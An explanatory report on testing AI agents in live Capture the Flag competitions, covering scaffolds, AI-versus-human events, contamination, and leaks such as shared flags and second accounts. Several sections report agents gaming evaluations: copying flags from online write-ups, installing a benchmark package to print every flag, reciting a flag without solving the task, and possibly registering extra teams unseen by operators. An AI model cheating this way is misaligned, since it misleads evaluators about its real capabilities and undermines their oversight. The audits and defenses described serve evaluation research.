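# Testing AI systems in live public competitions: threats to the results and ways to certify autonomy

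## Why AI systems are entered in live competitions

A live event is a public competition with a fixed start and end, whose organizers do not publish the tasks until it starts. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and researchers entered their systems in many such events, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and a long series of hacking competitions. One reason they enter is that the tasks are new, which lowers the risk that the answers were in a model's training data, as can happen with a fixed benchmark. The other is that large numbers of people attempt the same tasks over the same hours, so the scoreboard provides a human comparison for which a laboratory would otherwise have to recruit and pay participants.

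### How a hacking competition works

In a Capture the Flag competition (CTF), teams solve tasks to find secret strings, called flags, which they submit for points. The organizers hide the flags in programs, encrypted messages, websites or recorded network traffic, each with a deliberate weakness that a skilled team can exploit. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey of these competitions for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, traces the best-known contest, at the DEF CON security conference, back to 1996 and describes two main formats.

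Most public CTFs use the Jeopardy format. The organizers post a board of stand-alone tasks, and teams attempt them in any order, usually over one to a few days. Common categories include cryptography (break a flawed cipher), reverse engineering (work out what a compiled program does without its source code), web exploitation and forensics. Some tasks consist only of files to download, while others require the team to interact with a remote server.

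In one task at the 2025 Dragos OT CTF, a contest about industrial control systems, competitors received a program they were not allowed to run and a hint about "string theory". *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes how CAI, an AI system from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, took the hint literally and ran a standard command that lists the readable text inside a file. The output included the flag, `flag{d4ng3r_z0n3_st4t1c_4n4lys1s}`. The solution took 6 minutes 38 seconds and earned 400 points.

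Flags follow a published pattern, so a team usually knows at once when it has found one, and software can check submissions without a judge. The software checks only the submitted string, so the score does not depend on how the team obtained it.

Some events fix the value of each task in advance, while others lower it as more teams solve the task. The lower value applies even to teams that solved it earlier, so a team's total can fall. Many events also reward teams for "first blood", being the first to solve a task. Scoreboards rank teams by total points, and ties commonly go to the faster team.

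The second format is attack-and-defense. *Cyber Security Competitions*, an introduction by the CTF software maker CTFd, explains that every team gets the same vulnerable server software, attacks its opponents' servers and patches its own. Teams earn points for stealing flags and keeping their own services running. This format is closer to real security work, but it is complicated to run, so organizers rarely offer it to the general public.

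AI systems have also had some exposure to live defense. In early 2025, Anthropic entered its AI model Claude in two rounds of a collegiate contest in which teams defend a network against attackers supplied by the organizers. Claude came 10th of 28 in the first round and 6th of 9 in the second, though in the first round the attackers went easier on it than on the human teams.

### Agents and scaffolds

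A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model chooses a step, such as running a shell command or a short Python script. The software carries out the step and returns the output to the model, which then chooses the next one. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) calls this a plan–act–observe loop. In a CTF, the loop ends when the agent submits a valid flag or runs out of turns or resources.

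The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and retries. In OpenAI's in-house CTF tests, the scaffold, which OpenAI calls a "harness", lets the model run commands on a Linux machine with common hacking tools preinstalled (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

Scaffolds make a large difference to how well an AI agent performs. In March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in picoCTF, a contest aimed at high schoolers. Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed the task descriptions into the ordinary chat website by hand, and much faster once it could directly use Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. Tang and colleagues tested four scaffolds with three Claude models and found that performance varied sharply between scaffolds. The weaker models, however, had similarly low scores with every scaffold, because the model's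 ability limits how much a scaffold can help.

A CTF therefore scores the whole entry, not just the model. An entry is everything that competes under one team name: the model, the scaffold, the computing budget and any people involved.

### Four arrangements

AI systems meet competition tasks under four different arrangements, and the arrangement limits what anyone can compare the score with.

AI entries and human teams on a shared scoreboard solve the same tasks in the same hours and are ranked together. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in ASIS CTF, one of the highest-rated events of 2025. It finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one task. People helped by pasting the tasks into ChatGPT or using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and when ChatGPT's solution failed, they gave it the error message.

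In a separate AI track, AI teams attempt the same tasks in the same time window as human teams but compete in their own category. Hack The Box, a company that runs a platform for hacking practice, ran one at its NeuroGrid CTF in November 2025. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 156 AI-agent teams and 1,337 human-only teams registered for the same 36 tasks. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32. People oversaw the agents and could step in, so the label "AI team" was little evidence of autonomy.

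Some live competitions have no human competitors. The idea is older than language models. In 2016 the US defense research agency DARPA staged a hacking tournament between machines. In AI Village's *HalCTF*, a contest for the 2026 DEF CON conference, teams of up to five package and upload an agent, which then attacks the targets by itself. All agents send their model queries to one central service, so nobody gains from owning better hardware. The ranking doesn't show how the agents compare with people. AI-only contests can also reuse public tasks. CSAW, a student-run security competition, barred any human in the loop from its 2025 agent contest but used 50 tasks that were already public.

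The last arrangement leaves the agents off the scoreboard. Tang and colleagues ran a 24-hour CTF on a university campus with 95 participants and 17 newly written tasks, and in parallel ran twelve combinations of scaffold and model on the same tasks. The best combination earned 4,900 of 7,700 points for $96.32 in model fees, which would have put it second. Running the agents separately gives researchers more control over the conditions than an ordinary competitor has, but the resulting rank is hypothetical.

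### Palisade Research's two events of March 2025

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, brought AI entries to the shared scoreboards of two CTFs in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the design and results.

The first event, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours from 14 to 16 March, in partnership with Hack The Box. It offered 20 cryptography and reverse engineering tasks, listed as Very Easy to Medium on CTFtime, a site that catalogs CTFs and ranks teams. Palisade picked these categories to make entry simple, because teams could solve every task on their own computers. To set the difficulty, Palisade tested one of its agents, React&Plan, on older tasks of the same style and aimed for a level at which AI would solve about half the new tasks. The prize pool was $7,500.

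Palisade had trouble recruiting AI teams, and the resulting field was self-selected. It invited nine startups that build AI for offensive security, expecting that they would want to advertise a high rank. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov guess that these startups either had customers who needed no public proof or could already point to good results in bug bounty programs, where companies pay for reported flaws. One of three invited research groups and one of two invited frontier labs took part. The remaining entrants, Alias Robotics with CAI and three individuals, approached Palisade themselves.

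| Agent | Entered by | AI vs. Humans: solved of 20 | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved of 62 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Startup | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | Frontier lab | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| imperturbable | Individual | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | 65 | – | – |
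| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade Aider | Palisade | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

In AI vs. Humans, 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one task (152 human teams and six AI teams). Palisade's team ran two agents, so the table lists seven agents. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 tasks. CAI placed 20th, behind them, because it was the fastest of the teams that missed at least one task. No AI entry solved the last task, and by Anthropic's count only about 14% of the participating human teams did.

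FCT is almost certainly Anthropic's Claude. Palisade lists FCT as the only entry from a frontier lab, and Anthropic reports the same rank and 19 solves for Claude. The researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment that day and started the agent 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd if it had started on time.

The published counts differ slightly. Petrov and Volkov report seven agents, four of which solved 19 challenges, while Hack The Box reports eight AI teams, five of which solved 19. Anthropic reports a field of 161 teams, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report 163 and rank CAI 21st. These differences are too small to change the overall result, but they are a reason not to rely on any one exact rank.

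Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box event, followed from 21 to 26 March. It was much larger, with 8,129 registered teams, of which 3,994 solved at least one task. It was also less convenient for agents, since about two thirds of the tasks required interaction with an external machine. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first event, and two took part, with four agents between them. Palisade's three agents did badly, which Petrov and Volkov attributed to a scaffold they had not designed for external machines. CAI did better, but its makers stopped it after about three hours, when it was 22nd, and it finished 859th because the human teams kept playing. They had also paused it after three hours in AI vs. Humans, when it was sixth.

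Petrov and Volkov sum up the best results as top 5% and top 10%, percentages that take all registered teams as the base.

The March 2025 table is a useful example of how such an event runs, but its scores no longer show what AI can do. In April 2025, Claude failed to solve a single task in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest events of the year. By November, Reworr and colleagues reported that GPT-5 had placed among elite teams at ASIS. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,500 points separated the first team from the fiftieth in picoCTF 2025, while a year later the top 50 had all solved everything. It gives AI assistance as the most plausible main cause. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark included agents.

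### The case for open competitions

Besides producing a ranking, Petrov and Volkov wanted to study elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance out of a model on a given task. Safety organizations typically do this in-house, and if they do it poorly, they may conclude that a dangerous capability is absent when it is only hard to elicit.

Published benchmark scores have sometimes understated what AI systems can do. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported success rates of 5% on one class of memory attacks and 24% on a more advanced class. Google's Project Zero team made some straightforward changes to the agent and reached 100% and 76%. On InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of school-level capture-the-flag tasks, published success rates were 40% or less until Palisade researchers spent five weeks on elicitation and reached 92%.

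The proposed remedy is to offer a prize and let many teams try, so that no single team's blind spots limit the result. This is cheap because organizers already hold hundreds of CTFs a year, so a funder would mainly have to pay for prizes and coordination. The events also produce data on many human participants. Hack The Box measures how long the median participant takes from first opening a task to submitting its flag. Petrov and Volkov used these times from Cyber Apocalypse to estimate that AI had a 50% chance of solving a task that takes the median participant about an hour.

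AI vs. Humans supports this less than it seems to. Palisade's own entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with a prompt for CTF tasks, solved 19 of the 20 tasks. CAI, which took about 500 hours to develop, and imperturbable, which took 17 hours, solved the same number. An in-house test with Claude Code would therefore have found nearly everything the crowd found. The event did correct Palisade's expectation that AI would solve about half the tasks. Even React&Plan, the agent on which that expectation was based, exceeded it by solving 14.

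Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence that an outsider can find what an in-house test misses, although the AI entries did worse there. CAI solved four times as many tasks as the best of Palisade's agents, in about three hours. Anyone who had tested only with Palisade's scaffolds would have badly underestimated what was possible that week. But CAI was only one outside team, so its result doesn't show how often a small prize will attract the right outsider.

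Anthropic, which entered seven competitions between February and June 2025, has further reasons. A contest of a few days is too short to improve the model, so the result shows what the model and its operators can do at that moment. Long events also expose unusual failures. In one defense contest, a server responded to every login with an animated aquarium drawn in text characters. The animation filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The scaffold then summarized the session for a fresh copy of Claude, but the goal of logging in was lost.

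### The argument behind a live result

Developers and researchers sometimes cite an AI system's rank in a live event as evidence of what it can do. Their reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. The tasks are new to the entry: neither the tasks nor their solutions were in the model's training data.
2. Nothing leaks during the event: no solution, or useful part of one, reaches the entry while the clock is running.
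3. The entry worked alone: after the start, nobody did anything that could change what it submitted, beyond what the rules expressly allow.
4. The human field is a meaningful comparison: the competitors are people whose results show what people can do on these tasks.

Therefore, the result measures the AI's ability relative to people.

Each of the four premises can fail while the other three hold.

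## What new tasks protect against

The case for live events assumes that the tasks are new to the competing system. If a task is old, the model may have memorized its solution, or the agent may find it on the web.

Contamination is the presence of a task or its solution in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recite the flag, or it may remember the trick and find the flag faster than it could by analysis alone. Look-up happens during the test, when the agent searches the web, finds a write-up (a published explanation of how someone solved the task, often including the flag) and copies the method or the answer. This can happen even with a task that first appeared after the model's training ended. The two are easy to confuse because look-up is sometimes also called contamination. CAISI, the AI testing center of the US standards agency NIST, calls it "solution contamination", and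 *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "search-time contamination".

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent obtained the flag without solving the challenge. In one, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it had to examine, but called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it had to attack, so it searched the organizers' public code repository and found a write-up containing the flag. Software that checks only the flag would count both tasks as solved.

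### Web search on an old benchmark

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) measured how web access affects scores on old tasks. The researchers used 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. They ran D-CIPHER with and without web search. D-CIPHER is a scaffold in which a planner directs agents that carry out the steps. The agents had three attempts at each task. They solved 12.59% of the tasks without web search and 24.07% with it.

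The logs contained 71 cases of what Lee and colleagues call cheating, meaning reliance on an existing write-up or flag. In 63 cases the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it retrieved a write-up and used it to solve the task. One agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contained every flag, and printed the one it needed. If all three models in the study ran all 180 tasks, the rise comes to about 62 extra solves. The 71 cases could therefore account for the whole rise, although some of those attempts may have failed, and the agents might have solved some of the tasks anyway.

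The agents were not breaking a rule, since their instructions required them to begin with a web search and the sample plan for one category told them to research "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend this by arguing that human competitors also start by searching for related techniques. Some of the searches were harmless. In one task, the agent read general guides to hacking competitions, then found a function in the target program that prints the flag and made the program run it. The experiment shows what agents do when solutions are online and nobody forbids using them.

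Lee and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of memory. Using the version without web search, they told two of the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the task. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop of 29%. They take this as a sign that a significant part of the original success came from remembered solutions. The evidence is weak because the difference is only 14 solves and nobody knows how well a model can ignore what it has learned. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary hacking knowledge.

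More direct tests have found little recitation. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, gave nine newer models only the descriptions of reverse engineering tasks and asked for the flags. The models reproduced some flags from picoCTF, the high school contest, but recalled little from NYU CTF Bench, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues used. In the study by Milner and colleagues, human reviewers attributed nine of 1,056 recovered flags to memory. Neither test would catch a model that remembers the method and carries it out, because its trace would look like a genuine solution. This is a good reason to prefer new tasks to audits of old ones.

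### How several agents share one team account

To compare old tasks with new ones, Lee and colleagues needed to run several agents in the same live events. Registering each agent as its own team would have inflated the number of teams and distorted the ranking. In events where a task loses value with each solve, the extra teams could also have lowered human competitors' scores. With an ordinary shared account, once one agent solved a task, the others would have seen it as solved and lost the chance to attempt it.

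CTFusion, the system they built, avoids both problems by placing a proxy between the agents and the event's server. It works as follows:

1. The researchers register one team. A control panel assigns tasks to the agents and gives them comparable computing resources. Each agent runs in its own isolated container.
2. The agents get the task descriptions and files through an intermediary server, so CTFusion needs to download each file from the event only once.
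3. When an agent has a candidate flag, it submits the flag to the proxy instead of the event.
4. The proxy checks whether any agent has already solved the task. If none has, the proxy forwards the first correct flag to the event and records the result. If one has, the proxy checks the new flag itself and sends nothing to the event.
5. The proxy returns the result only to the agent that submitted the flag. The other agents continue to see the task as unsolved.

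The event therefore records at most one solve per task, no matter how many agents succeed. Until one agent has solved the task, wrong flags presumably still reach the event's server, because the proxy has no correct flag to compare them with.

The shared team still takes up a place on the scoreboard. Its score combines the solves of all its agents, so its official rank doesn't measure any single agent's performance. Lee and colleagues report a separate rank for each combination of model and scaffold, but these ranks are hypothetical.

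CTFusion works only with events that run on CTFd's software. Lee and colleagues found 45 such events among the 192 online competitions that CTFtime listed for January to August 2025.

### Lower scores on live tasks

Lee and colleagues ran six combinations in five CTFs in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. They used EnIGMA, an older scaffold, and D-CIPHER without web search.

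| Model | Scaffold | Solved in five live CTFs | Solved on NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.66% | 19.44% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 14.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.82% | 17.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.68% | 12.78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.11% | 12.22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 10.56% |

On average, the six combinations of model and scaffold solved 6.3% of the live tasks, a little under half the 14.4% they solved of the old ones. At SekaiCTF, five of the six did not earn a rank. When results were averaged over both scaffolds, the three models came in the same order on live and old tasks.

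The dates are consistent with contamination. Each model's training data ended after all the old tasks had appeared but before the first live event, so it could have included the old tasks but not the live ones.

The live tasks may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the events' weights on CTFtime, which reflect participation, results and community votes. The live events averaged 39.6 and the older ones 31.6. They call the difficulty "broadly comparable", but the live events were harder by this measure, although a weight describes a whole event rather than its individual tasks. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of difficulty and contamination, and call their results "indicative rather than definitive".

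The same problem occurs in mathematics. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares scores on olympiad problems from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems. All the models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the effect was mixed or reversed for some other contests, probably because difficulty also varied.

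The absolute scores in CTFusion do not show what AI can do now. The models were already dated, since Anthropic had released Claude 4 before the first of the five events. Lee and colleagues also capped each attempt at about $3 in model fees, and 45% of the failed attempts on the old benchmark ended because they reached that cap. The live events were too short to repeat the runs enough times to calculate confidence intervals. Judging from the percentages, there were about 176 live tasks. The best combination solved 17 and the three weakest solved nine each, so a few more or fewer solves would change the comparison between models.

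### How often agents look up solutions

Solutions are also online for many of the 40 tasks in Cybench, another benchmark drawn from past CTFs. Two audits of agents' traces (step-by-step records of their outputs and tool calls) produced very different estimates of how often agents use these solutions.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026) ran each of 22 models on each of the 23 medium-difficulty tasks under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 traces. Under the set with no warning against cheating, 78 of the models' 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated at least once. In nearly all cases they searched the web for solutions, and in the rest they tried to read the flag from the test system itself.

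Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, reported that agents cheated to solve Cybench tasks in 0.3% of the logs, which they describe as a lower bound. CAISI found four such solves, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's earlier model o3.

Part of the gap arises because Dreadnode's figure is a share of passes, while CAISI's is a share of all logs, including failures. The 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all 506 runs without a warning, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure.

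The audits also used different criteria for what to count. CAISI counted a run only if the look-up led directly to the solution, and people checked every such case. Dreadnode counted a pass if the trace contained any sign of cheating. A search that included the competition's name was enough, even if the agent found nothing useful.

Different detection methods widened the gap further. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI reviewers scored each trace, and a case counted only if their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. Dreadnode used one AI judge, which overlooked signs of cheating in long traces, so the team added a deliberately oversensitive program that searched for suspicious patterns. The judge and a human reviewer then resolved the disagreements.

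Finally, the agents differed. Dreadnode gave its agents dedicated tools for searching the web and fetching pages, whereas CAISI's agents had to reach the internet through a command line or Python. CAISI's models were also older, and only the two most capable ones solved a task this way.

CAISI's instructions for Cybench did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating, but that does not explain CAISI's low figure.

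Other audits fall between the two. Milner and colleagues found that 17 of their 1,056 flags, or 1.6%, came from memory or look-up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures include failed attempts and methods other than look-up, such as attacking systems outside the test. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating does not inflate its published capability results.

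Models may look up solutions to tasks they are able to solve. When Dreadnode told them to solve each challenge legitimately, without searching for solutions, the share of passes involving cheating fell to 14.7%, and the average share of tasks solved without cheating rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks without this instruction, but only eight of them cleanly. With the instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues describe its original score as inflated 2.4 times, but the second run suggests that it could have solved most of the tasks whose answers it looked up. The 37.1% figure is therefore better evidence of how often agents take an available shortcut than of how far their scores overstate their ability.

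Evaluators can stop agents from looking up solutions by cutting off the internet, but agents also use it for legitimate purposes. CAISI saw them install software, read documentation and consult FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that is useful for breaking ciphers. Its hacking tests now allow package installation and access to approved sites. A live event doesn't need to restrict internet access until someone posts a solution, because there is no answer online for agents to copy.

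### What newness does not ensure

An unpublished task can still rest on an old idea. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 Python tasks that strong models could already solve and rewrote the code without changing the underlying weakness. When they inserted useless functions, the models succeeded 94.3% of the time. Success fell to 64.0% when they combined several kinds of clutter, and to 28.4% when they ran the code through a tool that scrambles it. A task that puts an old weakness into lightly altered code may therefore be only slightly harder for a model than the original. The experiment cannot show whether the models recognized the old tasks or solved them from scratch.

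When tasks reuse old ideas, a high score may reflect wide knowledge of known tricks rather than an ability to find new ones. Reuse is not unfair in itself, since human competitors study old write-ups too, but a language model can draw on far more of them than any person has read.

Competition organizers try to avoid repeating problems, and *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent mathematics competitions, relies on them to check that similar problems have not appeared before. Avoiding repetition is hard to keep up. In *PRIMES STEP Experience* (2026), a former gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad recalls that contests in different countries used to share problem ideas. Now the solution to an interesting problem is online an hour later, so nobody can reuse the problem, and she thinks good new ideas have become harder to find.

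New tasks can also be badly built. Milner and colleagues found 151 flags that agents had obtained through direct exposure, without carrying out the intended attack, almost nine times as many as came from memory or look-up. The benchmarks in that study were old, but new tasks can contain the same mistake. Outsiders may struggle to tell such a mistake from an easy task. CAI solved a task at the Dragos contest with one command, which could look like the result of a mistake, but the hint about "string theory" suggests that the organizers intended it.

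The protection also expires, at different speeds for contamination and look-up. Contamination becomes possible once a developer trains a model on data collected after the task was published. MathArena therefore displays a warning beside any model released after the competition, and *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* recommends using contests no more than three to six months old. An event that reuses public tasks, as CSAW's 2025 agent contest did, lacks this protection even if it is held live.

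An agent can look up a task's solution as soon as someone posts it, and copies accumulate from then on. Wang and colleagues found that a research agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical benchmark from 2022, compared with about 1% for MedXpertQA, from 2025. An agent with web access that attempts a CTF task the day after the event is thus taking a different test from the one the competitors took. Even during the event, a new task protects against look-up only until someone who has solved it shares the answer.

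## Leaks while the event is running

A leak during an event can be a flag, an exploit (the code or input that carries out the attack) or just a hint about where to look. Competitors shared all of these long before language models could solve any challenges, and the best measurement of this sharing comes from a 2014 school contest.

### Flags passed between teams

In most CTFs, every team gets the same flag for the same task, so a copied flag looks just like an earned one. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, by Burket, Chapman and colleagues, describes how picoCTF varied the flags between teams for ten of its 66 tasks in 2014. The organizers generated 100 versions of each of these tasks, gave each version its own flag and assigned the versions to teams at random. When a team submitted a flag that was wrong for its own version but right for another, it had probably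 copied the flag.

Over 12 days the organizers found 530 cases of copied flags, involving 460 of the 3,185 eligible teams (14%). That is one case for every 31 of the 16,604 correct submissions. Burket and colleagues describe sharing as relatively infrequent because copied flags made up only 0.8% of all submissions to the ten tasks, but most of the submissions in that total were ordinary wrong answers. None of the teams that copied flags won prize money.

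The count may be too low or too high. It misses copying between teams that had the same version. It may also include guesses, because the task with the most cases, 165, used the names of Disney songs as flags. Burket and colleagues suspect word of mouth, because the titles in these cases were four times more likely to contain spaces, which the decrypted text lacked. But a team guessing songs from memory would type the spaces too.

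The researchers found a likely source for three quarters of the cases, and 71% of those flags came from another team at the same school. Not all of this was cheating in the usual sense, since students at one school who had played in class later formed a new team and reused flags they had found themselves.

Private trades seem to be less common among experienced players. In a 2022 post on gynvael.coldwind.pl, a player with almost 20 years of experience calls offers to swap one flag for another "pretty rare".

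A privately shared flag normally reaches an AI entry through a person, who pastes it into the prompt or submits it directly, so someone on the team knows about the leak, though the person who publishes the result may not. An agent that can read the team's chat could also find the flag there by itself.

An operator who enters an agent in an obscure CTF might unknowingly leak flags to a cheater in another event. The same post describes a scheme in which a cheater registers a fake international CTF that runs at the same time as a small local one. The fake event gives its entrants the local event's tasks and forwards their flags to the cheater's account at the local event.

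### Solutions posted before the close

Two of the leaks at picoCTF 2014 were public. Five days into the contest, a player began posting videos of solutions on YouTube, and one video showed the flag `flag_2238`. Teams with other versions of that task immediately began submitting it in large numbers. In the other leak, a student asked for help with a cipher task on Stack Overflow, and other users eventually posted the decrypted message and the flag. The posted flag accounted for 47 of the 56 copying cases on that task. Only 13% of the teams that submitted it went on to solve the task themselves, compared with 68% across all copying cases.

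An agent with web access can find a posted solution by searching for the task's name or a line of the encrypted message, without any contact with the person who posted it. The operator may have intended only to let the agent read documentation.

An agent can also get solutions without the web. In some tasks, all teams attack the same server, and the post on gynvael.coldwind.pl describes players searching it for what other teams left behind. They find exploits in the directory for temporary files, or log in to test accounts with passwords such as "asdf". Someone has published a tool for finding such leftovers. An agent that lists the files on a server it has just broken into could find them too, even with its web access blocked. The post's author is not convinced that using them is abuse.

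The operator would learn of either kind of leak only by reading the trace, because checking just the command that produced the flag is not enough. Milner and colleagues tested a program that sorts these commands by keyword. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags that agents had obtained through a visible attack and for 29.0% of those without adequate support, so it was practically useless. The same command can be legitimate analysis or can print a flag left exposed, depending on what came before it. Requests to outside websites are easier to spot, and an operator who records them at least knows which parts of the trace to read first.

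### Second accounts and the BYUCTF bans

Organizers may limit the number of attempts on tasks whose answers a team could guess, such as open-source intelligence (OSINT) tasks, in which competitors search public sources for a name, place or other fact. A team with a second account can test its guesses there and enter only the right one on its main account. Some older events also let teams exchange points for hints, and cheaters used a second account to get the hints without lowering their main account's score.

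An agent can use a second account to check answers. An operator who enters several copies of an agent under different names gains the same advantage if the copies share flags or failed guesses, which is one reason CTFusion keeps its agents apart. An agent with a browser and an email address could in principle register a team without its operator's knowledge, and only its trace or the event's registration records would reveal this.

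Second accounts were by far the most common non-AI cheating that organizers detected at BYUCTF 2026, a large international CTF run at Brigham Young University. In camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), one of the organizers reports having expected to ban five to seven of the top 25 teams. Instead, the organizers banned all of the first 21, and another seven before they had found two clean teams. They banned 65 in total to get a clean top ten, gave up on a top 25, and published the scoreboard days late.

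The 65 bans cover two kinds of offense. Some teams used AI to solve tasks, which BYUCTF prohibited, for example by pointing an agent at the platform or giving a task file to ChatGPT. The organizers often found this hard to prove and relied on people who knew the tasks well. Other teams shared flags or used several accounts. Only this second kind of offense relates to leaks, because a chatbot's solution does not come from another competitor. The total therefore doesn't show how many teams leaked solutions or how many used AI. It is also a poor measure of how fast cheating has grown, because the organizers disqualified very few teams in 2025 but, as the author admits, may not have been looking for cheating then.

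The organizers chose not to name the banned teams. They had banned the vast majority of these teams for the actions of a single member, and the other members had usually competed honestly. The number of banned teams is thus a poor measure of how many solves were illegitimate. In an AI entry run by several people, one member could likewise submit a copied flag, and the others would see only that the task was solved.

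Late bans also change what a rank means. If the organizers of BYUCTF worked down the scoreboard in order, the tenth clean team had originally ranked 75th. A developer who records an agent's rank when the event closes, before any such review, may be comparing the agent with teams the organizers will later remove.

### What the scoreboard gives away

Most live scoreboards show how many teams have solved each task. In events where a task loses value with every solve, teams can also work out this number from the task's current value. If 200 teams solve a task within an hour, it almost certainly has a short solution, and a team stuck on it can conclude that it has overlooked something simple.

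Human teams use solve counts to decide what to work on, which is why the developers of rCTF, a platform for running CTFs, want standings to stay visible throughout an event (rCTF's *Things we will not implement*). High counts can also discourage players. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview with a national-level cryptography player who now finds that everything already has dozens of solves, which the player called very demotivating. Where agents produce many of the solves, the count also becomes a worse guide to what a person will find easy.

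Agents can use the same numbers. In 2025, Hack The Box ran an internal contest with ten easy tasks to test a connection between AI models and its platform. *Attack of the Agents* (b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0, 2025) reports that one agent, working almost entirely by itself, looked up point values, submission statistics and categories, tried to pick the easiest tasks first, and solved four of the ten. An operator can find such look-ups in the trace. If the scaffold automatically includes solve counts with each task description, the agent doesn't need to look them up, so the operator can more easily miss that it has them.

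The effect is probably small for an agent with enough computing budget to attempt every task. Macaulay and colleagues built an agent that downloaded every task from a beginner-oriented university CTF through the platform's interface and started a separate solver for each. It solved 20 tasks in under ten minutes. Solve counts could still help such an agent decide which failed tasks to retry.

This information doesn't favor the agent on a shared scoreboard, because the human teams see it too. It matters more when someone uses the result to predict an agent's performance in real security work, where no counter shows that 200 people have already found the flaw.

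Some organizers hide the standings near the end. BYU's cybersecurity camp freezes its scoreboard for the last two and a half hours of a four-day contest, while scoring continues. The developers of rCTF refuse to offer a freeze because it takes away information that teams use. A freeze comes too late to affect most solves, and it helps against this kind of leak only if it also hides solve counts and point values.

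### Defenses and their limits

Giving each team a different flag provides more direct evidence of copying than any other defense, and it also identifies the source. When a flag appeared online during picoCTF 2014, the organizers could usually tell which team had received it and ask the player to take it down. Most of these players had posted by accident or misunderstood the rules, and they responded quickly. In more extreme cases, the organizers locked the team's account.

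Current software automates much of this. According to rCTF's *Flag providers*, the platform can create a random flag for each team by varying the letters of a phrase or adding ten random characters. If a team submits another team's flag, rCTF accepts it but records the solve as cheated. picoCTF rejected such flags, which kept the points off the scoreboard but could alert copiers that the flags differed. rCTF's method doesn't alert the copier, but the scoreboard is wrong until the organizers act.

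rCTF can place one of these flags on a server that it starts for a single team, or give it to an automated visitor that the team is supposed to attack. It cannot put one in a downloadable file, because every team gets the same files. picoCTF generated separate files for each version, but this introduced errors. One task used a random key to scramble the flag, but in one of the 100 versions the key was zero, which left the flag in plain text. In another task, a bug made the checker reject correct flags in about one version in 13 until the organizers fixed it half an hour into the contest.

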